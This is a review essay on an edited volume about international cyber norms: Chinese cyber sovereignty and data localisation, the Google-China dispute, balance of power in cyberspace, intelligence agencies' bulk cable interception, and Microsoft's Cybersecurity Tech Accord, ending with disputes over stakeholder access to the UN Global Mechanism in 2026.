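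Rogier Creemers traces China's idea of sovereignty to its experience of foreign powers. After the First World War, Chinese diplomats appealed to self-determination to recover the German-held territories in Shandong, but the victors gave them to Japan. Many Chinese concluded that strong states use international law as a tool and that China needed power of its own. Western support for the Tiananmen protesters in 1989 added to the distrust. For the Communist Party, sovereignty has since meant above all that outsiders may not interfere with China's political system.

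Official Chinese documents are vague about what cyber sovereignty requires, but Creemers finds three principles in them. The first is that a government has rights against other states, so none may tell it what its citizens should be free to read or how to develop its technology industry. The second is that a government has authority over companies, engineers and civil society groups. It may consult them, but they do not have the last word. The third is equality among states, by which China chiefly means that the United States should lose its special position. This also appeals to smaller countries, which helps explain why so many voted for the OEWG.

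China needs practical means to make these claims real, and Creemers groups them into three strategies:

- *Territorialization* means creating borders online. The government blocks foreign content where cables enter the country, and it requires certain data and equipment to stay inside.
- *Indigenization* means replacing foreign technology with Chinese products.
- *Investment* means paying for the research, training and companies that could supply those products.

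In 2014, a party journal claimed that 82 percent of servers in China, 95.6 percent of operating systems and 91.7 percent of databases came from abroad. That year Microsoft announced it would end support for Windows XP, which most Chinese computers still used. China replaced foreign technology fastest in phones. By the time Creemers was writing, four Chinese brands held over 80 percent of the domestic market, and Apple's share had fallen from 27 percent in 2015 to 5 percent in late 2019. But phone sales overstate China's progress, because its operating systems and semiconductors still lagged far behind.

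The rule on keeping data in China shows how complicated territorialization became. The first draft of the Cybersecurity Law, in July 2015, required operators of critical infrastructure to store citizens' personal information and "other important data" in China. It defined critical infrastructure very broadly but didn't define important data. The next draft changed this to "important business data", after Chinese firms and other domestic parties commented. Forty foreign business groups asked for changes but didn't get them. A third draft, in November 2016, dropped the word "citizen", which suggested that foreigners' data had to stay too. The final law kept that change but went back to "important data", which it still didn't define.

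In April 2017 the regulator tried to extend the duty to every "network operator", which covered anyone who owned or managed a network. Officials disagreed among themselves, and the United States and Japan led opposition at the World Trade Organization. The government never adopted that draft, and two narrower ones followed in 2019. One excluded most internal business information from "important data", and the other required security checks before companies sent personal data abroad. Neither was in force when the book went to press.

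State power alone does not explain these drafts. The Chinese state could pass whatever law it liked, but each wider definition threatened to burden Chinese companies and stretch the agencies enforcing it. Foreign pressure mattered when it came from major trading partners and coincided with doubts in Beijing. Creemers also thinks the gap between China and the West is smaller than the rhetoric suggests, since European officials have begun to speak of "digital sovereignty" and some Western governments have banned Chinese suppliers. He expects their views to converge somewhat, but does not expect this to lead to more cooperation.

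### Settling disputes without agreeing

Geoffrey Hoffman looks at a dispute that China and an American company did settle for a time. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen its intellectual property and tried to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, demanded an explanation and nine days later gave a speech on Internet freedom. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that hacking was illegal in China and that foreign companies had to obey the law, but she would not say whether the ban applied to the government's hackers.

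Hoffman treats these moves as signals, meaning words or actions intended to change how others see the sender. A signal is believable if the sender stands to lose something by it, and here each party had made public commitments that it would lose face by abandoning. They settled the dispute by adjusting the details. Google first sent its Chinese users automatically to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. When the authorities refused to renew its licence on those terms, it put up a page containing only a link to the same site. The authorities renewed the licence in July. This let Google say that it no longer censored results and China say that the company had obeyed the law.

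Hoffman suggests that careful signaling can help governments deal with hacking separately from Internet freedom, on which they will not agree. The Google case is weak evidence for this. The bargain was about censorship, it didn't stop Chinese espionage, and China blocked the Hong Kong site in 2014. A better example is the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi on cyber espionage, which left out censorship. But relations soon deteriorated, which weakened that kind of cooperation too.

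Not every government belongs to one camp. James Shires writes about Egypt and the Gulf states, whose cybersecurity and cybercrime laws put them closer to Russia and China, but whose security ties are with the West. Ideology alone does not easily explain their position. A government's vote for a Russian resolution may therefore reflect its attitude to online speech without showing whose side it would take in a crisis.

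### Whether cyber power can balance

Alexander Klimburg and Louk Faesen ask whether such rivals could live with an order that none of them fully likes. They start from balance-of-power theory, in which states have no authority above them and therefore resist any state that threatens to dominate the rest, by arming themselves or forming alliances. They use the version of Henry Kissinger, who sought stability but accepted that crises and even wars might still occur. Every major power has to remain a little dissatisfied, because complete security for one would mean insecurity for all the others.

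In Kissinger's theory, there must be a rough equilibrium of forces, and the major powers must accept some common idea of who the main actors are and how they may behave. Klimburg and Faesen call this acceptance the "legitimizing principle" and argue that in cyberspace it is multistakeholder governance, because engineers write the Internet's code and companies own most of its cables and services. They add that if governments replaced the Internet Engineering Task Force, the mostly volunteer body that sets technical standards, with their own organisation, the volunteers would carry on without it.

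Equilibrium is the harder condition to meet, because nobody can count cyber weapons the way they can count army divisions. An attack succeeds mainly because the victim's defences are poor, so it reveals little about the attacker's best tools. A software patch can make an arsenal useless before its owner has used it. Others can also copy a tool, as happened with EternalBlue, an American exploit that leaked and was later used in NotPetya. Even a known intrusion is ambiguous, for the reason the editors give in their introduction.

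Klimburg and Faesen reply that power has always depended partly on perception, so states can calculate a balance from a shared impression of each other's abilities. But an impression is a weak substitute for knowledge, since a state that overestimates its rival will build more weapons and one that underestimates it may take a foolish risk. These mistakes are hard to correct, because a state that demonstrates a cyber weapon gives its rival a chance to defend against it. Klimburg and Faesen themselves conclude that an equilibrium in cyberspace is currently impossible. A balance could still exist in states' combined military, economic and cyber power, but cyberspace would then be only one part of it.

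The chapter assesses three approaches that states have proposed. Arms control would help most, because governments would have to be more open about their capabilities, but it is also the hardest to achieve. States can't agree on what a cyber weapon is, and security researchers need many of the same tools to test systems. The chapter envisages at most an agreement against spreading such capabilities, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

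Cooperation between police forces is easier and builds some confidence, but it hardly affects what a military can do. Klimburg and Faesen judged police cooperation the most likely of the three approaches to succeed, and the cybercrime convention suggests they were right. They wanted treaties to focus on legal assistance and not list specific crimes, and the dispute over the protocol is about such a list.

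The remaining approach is to put states in charge of Internet governance, for example through the UN's telecommunications agency. Klimburg and Faesen think states would gain little from this, because they already have equal power in Internet governance. In 2016 the United States gave up its last formal role in ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages domain names. China is less sure that power is equal because, as Creemers explains, ICANN is still an American corporation, and China worries that the US government could force it to limit services to China.

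That worry points to a problem with their second condition. Kissinger's definition requires the major powers to accept the principle of legitimacy, but Russia largely rejects multistakeholder governance and China accepts only a version in which the state makes the final decisions. Klimburg and Faesen answer that governments have no choice because of the technical reality. But China has blocked foreign sites, excluded foreign platforms and set up its own system for Chinese-language domain names while staying connected to everyone else, so a state can evidently take a great deal of control without replacing the engineers.

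They suggest a conference modelled on the Helsinki process of the 1970s, in which the Soviet and Western blocs negotiated over security and human rights side by side. The plan comes from Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who proposed four "baskets": cybersecurity, the digital economy, human rights, and technology. Diplomats would negotiate each one separately, with companies and civil society taking part to different degrees, but a government could give way in one basket to gain something in another. The result would not be legally binding, which might reassure doubters, but Russia would probably object, since it wants a treaty. They also expect the United States to be as hesitant as it was about the Helsinki process.

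## The case that companies and intelligence agencies also set norms

Even the Helsinki-style conference that Klimburg and Faesen propose would leave the main decisions with governments. The book's last four chapters look at other groups that shape the rules. Intelligence agencies repeat a practice until governments treat it as normal, while companies and campaign groups write their own rules and ask others to adopt them.

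### Bulk collection

Ilina Georgieva studies bulk collection, in which an agency gathers huge quantities of communications without a particular target and searches them later. She compares Britain's GCHQ, France's DGSE and Germany's BND. Much of her evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013.

All three agencies tapped communications cables. GCHQ placed interceptors on about 200 transatlantic cables where they come ashore in Britain. The DGSE gained access to some two dozen undersea cables with help from the telecom companies Orange and Alcatel-Lucent. The BND tapped Deutsche Telekom's cables with equipment from the NSA, and later took traffic from about 25 Internet providers at an exchange in Frankfurt. At the time, France had no proper legal framework for the practice, and Germany had no statute on traffic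 that began and ended abroad.

Although nobody negotiated any of this, Georgieva argues that it became a norm inside the intelligence community as agencies adopted the same method, shared data and equipment, and assumed their partners did the same. In norm-cycle terms, the agencies had internalised the norm before the public knew about it. She adds that outsiders' disapproval doesn't matter at this stage, because a norm exists if the community that follows it thinks the behaviour appropriate.

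After the leaks, the agencies had to persuade people outside that community. Officials talked about the terrorist plots they had stopped and the harm the leaks had done, and Georgieva cites research finding that the media largely adopted this security argument and paid less attention to individual rights. France then passed two laws in 2015, and Britain and Germany each passed one in 2016. All four laws gave bulk interception a firmer legal basis. Before the German reform, bulk interception already made up as much as 90 percent of the BND's strategic surveillance, by one estimate. Georgieva concludes that the agencies have "normative power", the political scientist Ian Manners's term for the ability to define what counts as normal.

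The laws are Georgieva's best evidence. Agencies might all tap cables simply because it is useful, but a parliament that votes to allow it has in some sense accepted it. However, the three parliaments accepted that their own agencies could collect foreigners' communications. An international norm would also require governments to accept being the target, and Georgieva does not show that they do. Brazil's president called American surveillance a breach of international law in 2013. The German reform explicitly lets the BND spy on EU member states and institutions, but that does not show that those governments agree to it. Civil society groups have also challenged the new laws in court.

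Her choice of cases is also a problem because all three agencies cooperated with the NSA, so their similar methods may reflect the habits of one alliance. She makes a good case for a norm among these partners, but she would need evidence from agencies outside the alliance, such as Russia's and China's, to call it international.

### How private proposals might become custom

Intelligence agencies are part of the state, so their conduct, unlike a company's, can count as state practice when lawyers look for a customary rule. Jacqueline Eggenschwiler and Joanna Kulesza acknowledge that private initiatives fit poorly into the traditional account of custom, but think such initiatives can still influence what states come to accept.

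Several of their examples date from 2017 and 2018. The German manufacturer Siemens and eight partner companies launched a Charter of Trust at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018. It calls for binding rules, but its ten principles mostly concern how companies should design and supply secure products. The ICT4Peace Foundation, working with Leiden University, published a commentary on how governments could carry out the UN norms.

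The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace tried to write norms for states as well as companies. Its 28 commissioners included scholars, chief executives and former policy makers. In November 2017 they proposed that nobody should intentionally and substantially damage the "public core" of the Internet, roughly the main protocols and infrastructure that keep the whole network running. They later added seven more norms, on subjects such as tampering with products and taking over other people's devices to form botnets.

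Eggenschwiler and Kulesza explain the influence of such proposals through global administrative law, a school of legal thought that studies rule-making outside formal treaties, including by private bodies. A private group can publicly condemn a kind of attack, interpret a norm that diplomats left vague, or supply wording for governments to copy. If governments repeat the wording and act on it for long enough, a customary rule may form. That rule would rest on the governments' own practice and sense of obligation, so the theory does not really need private groups to have lawmaking power, although the chapter suggests at one point that they might have it.

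The public core norm has advanced furthest in this way. The Paris Call, a French declaration of 2018, and the EU's Cybersecurity Act both took up the idea. But Broeders first set it out in a study published by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, and the commission adopted it later, so it isn't a purely private invention.

For the other initiatives, the chapter shows that private groups made proposals in diplomatic language, but not that any state changed its behaviour as a result. It also covers only "benevolent" groups, those that try to improve security. Companies that sell hacking tools may shape expectations just as much, because each sale gives other governments reason to think they can buy the same tools. In the chapter on Egypt and the Gulf, Shires mentions that Saudi dissidents in Canada had Israeli-made spyware on their devices, and that researchers believed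 the Saudi government controlled it.

### From a Digital Geneva Convention to the Tech Accord

Microsoft has campaigned for norms more visibly than any other company. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention in which states would promise not to attack the private sector. He compared technology companies to the Red Cross and said they should become a neutral "Digital Switzerland". Governments did not take up the idea, and by November 2018 Smith was calling it a long-term aspiration. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which required nothing of governments.

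| | Digital Geneva Convention (proposed 2017) | Tech Accord (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | States | Technology companies |
| Attacks | Do not target companies or critical infrastructure, and limit cyber weapons | Do not help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises" |
| Defence | Help companies detect attacks and recover from them | Protect all customers, whatever the attacker's motive |
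| Software flaws | Report them to the maker and do not stockpile them | Work with others to coordinate their disclosure |

Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez point out that the promise about attacks has a large gap, because it does not stop a company from helping one state attack another. It also does not cover court orders and other legal demands for data, which a government can often use to get what it would otherwise have to steal.

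They wanted to know why Microsoft started the accord and why others joined. To answer the first question, they compared Microsoft's history with a model of how businesses adopt human rights norms. In this model, a company is at first quietly complicit in abuses. Under pressure it makes concessions, then accepts the norm, and finally promotes it so that competitors have to meet the same standard.

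Microsoft fits the sequence fairly well. In 2007 it became the first partner in PRISM, an NSA programme for obtaining users' data from technology companies. Snowden's disclosures made this public in 2013, when Microsoft's advertising slogan was "Your privacy is our priority". That December it joined Apple, Google and others in asking the US government to limit surveillance, and Smith likened government snooping to a cyberattack. Microsoft then campaigned for norms, and Smith said the accord was partly meant to "create a floor" for the industry. Gorwa and Peez conclude that Microsoft was trying to win back its customers' trust.

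This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato, who wrote the book's other chapter on Microsoft, mention a company timeline from 2012 that already planned work on cybersecurity norms for 2015. Snowden's leaks came a year after that timeline, so they cannot have prompted the plan, though they may have made it more urgent. Google also signed the 2013 letter but stayed out of the accord.

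To find out why others joined, Gorwa and Peez sorted the 110 companies that were members in July 2019 by industry, region and joining date, and collected their public statements. (The editors' introduction gives a later figure of over 120.) More than half the members were American, and none came from China, Russia or Israel. Forty had issued a statement. Small companies were especially keen to be associated with famous ones. The Czech antivirus firm Avast, for example, announced that it had joined "Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, and thirty other tech giants".

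Signing the accord committed companies to little. It consisted of four principles in eight sentences. One line promised public reports on progress, but there was no means of enforcement. By contrast, the Global Network Initiative, an older agreement on privacy and censorship, has independent assessors check its members every two years. The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Some described it as a campaign against cybercrime, and one compared it to NATO's promise of collective defence. Gorwa and Peez conclude that the accord offered good publicity and "very little of the normative obligation" that its legal language suggested.

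They admit that publicity cannot fully explain why companies joined, because Facebook, Cisco, Dell and other large members issued no statement. They also accept that a loose agreement may attract members first and become stricter later.

### Inside Microsoft

Hurel and Lobato examine how Microsoft tries to shape norms, not why. They list four interviews with unnamed Microsoft representatives from September and October 2019, and also read company documents and attended conferences. The interviews are few and come from people with an interest in presenting the company well, but they show how staff explained their work.

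Hurel and Lobato call Microsoft's public campaign only "the tip of the iceberg". The company's Digital Diplomacy team deals with international talks, and its legal and external affairs department contributes to policy forums. Its Digital Crimes Unit works with police forces and has taken down domains used by Russian hackers. Microsoft also runs transparency centres in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Brazil and China, where governments can inspect its source code. Hurel and Lobato see each of these as a way of spreading expectations about how governments and companies should treat each other.

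The centres show why Microsoft's principles and profits are hard to separate. After 2014 the company built its business around cloud services, so customers had to trust it with their data. One interviewee said Microsoft would probably lose clients, especially governments, if it couldn't show that its products were safe. But an interviewee also said that one country's government had never requested the code, and Hurel and Lobato suggest that officials there may have lacked the skills to examine it. The offer may still reassure a government that never takes it up, but it then does little to check that the products are safe.

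The two chapters agree that Microsoft behaves somewhat like a diplomat and that commercial motives don't rule out sincere ones. They disagree mainly about what counts as a norm. Gorwa and Peez look for a shared understanding and find that the accord's members barely have one. Hurel and Lobato look for norms in products, services and working relationships as well as in texts, so they find many more. Their approach reveals influence that a study of public declarations would miss. But if a sales contract or a code inspection can be norm-making, it is hard to say what isn't, or to tell whether Microsoft has succeeded.

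Both chapters also raise the question of whose side Microsoft would take if its users' interests conflicted with the US government's. Gorwa and Peez imagine the NSA breaking into a server that Microsoft rents to a customer in a hostile country. Under the accord, Microsoft should defend that customer against the US government.

The evidence is mixed. After Snowden's leaks, Microsoft took the US government to court over surveillance, and it fought an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland. But it had earlier cooperated with PRISM, and the number of Skype calls the NSA collected tripled after Microsoft bought the service. One interviewee told Hurel and Lobato that some Latin American governments had distrusted the company because it answers to American law. Another stressed that the local subsidiary answers to the law of the country where it works. Hurel and Lobato leave the question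 open. Microsoft may have little choice, since it can contest a lawful order from its home government but must obey if it loses. Its promise to users offers more protection against secret hacking, which it can try to block.

### Who gets into the room

In their introduction, Broeders and van den Berg reply to these chapters that calling Microsoft "quasi-diplomatic" leads back to diplomatic negotiations, where states hold the seats. Hurel and Lobato observed that Microsoft was perhaps the only company that regularly got into closed negotiations on norms, but one of their examples is a private meeting of civil society groups after an EU conference in 2019, not a meeting of governments.

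The Cybersecurity Tech Accord has grown since then, reaching 162 signatories when the phone maker Motorola joined. It now also lobbies regularly. In early 2025 it commented on a code of practice for states on commercial hacking tools, a trade that Eggenschwiler and Kulesza left out. In another statement, it warned governments that conflicting cybersecurity laws and reporting duties could do harm. Its members have an obvious interest in this, because they have to comply with them.

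In its eighth annual report, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord describes the industry as "far more than a provider of technology" and says the UN's Global Mechanism will fall short without meaningful participation from outside government. Governments have offered companies a smaller role. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation* reports that delegations at the Mechanism's opening session in March 2026 agreed that it must remain intergovernmental, and that many wanted to hear from companies, academics and civil society, but only "in line with agreed modalities".

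Those rules let states object to applicants. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker complains that states had objected to more than 60 organisations, including universities and technical bodies, without giving any reason. The speaker asked those states to give their reasons and praised the EU and its members for their openness. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* warns that because the forum is permanent, any inequality it fails to correct will grow over time.

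The next dispute is over the forum's thematic groups, which Rupp (2026) describes in *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* as its driving force. In a joint statement of 17 July 2026 published by Global Partners Digital (2026), the signatories called for open participation in these informal groups, which they distinguished from the formal plenaries and review conferences. They also asked governments to keep the organisations facing objections informed about the discussions.
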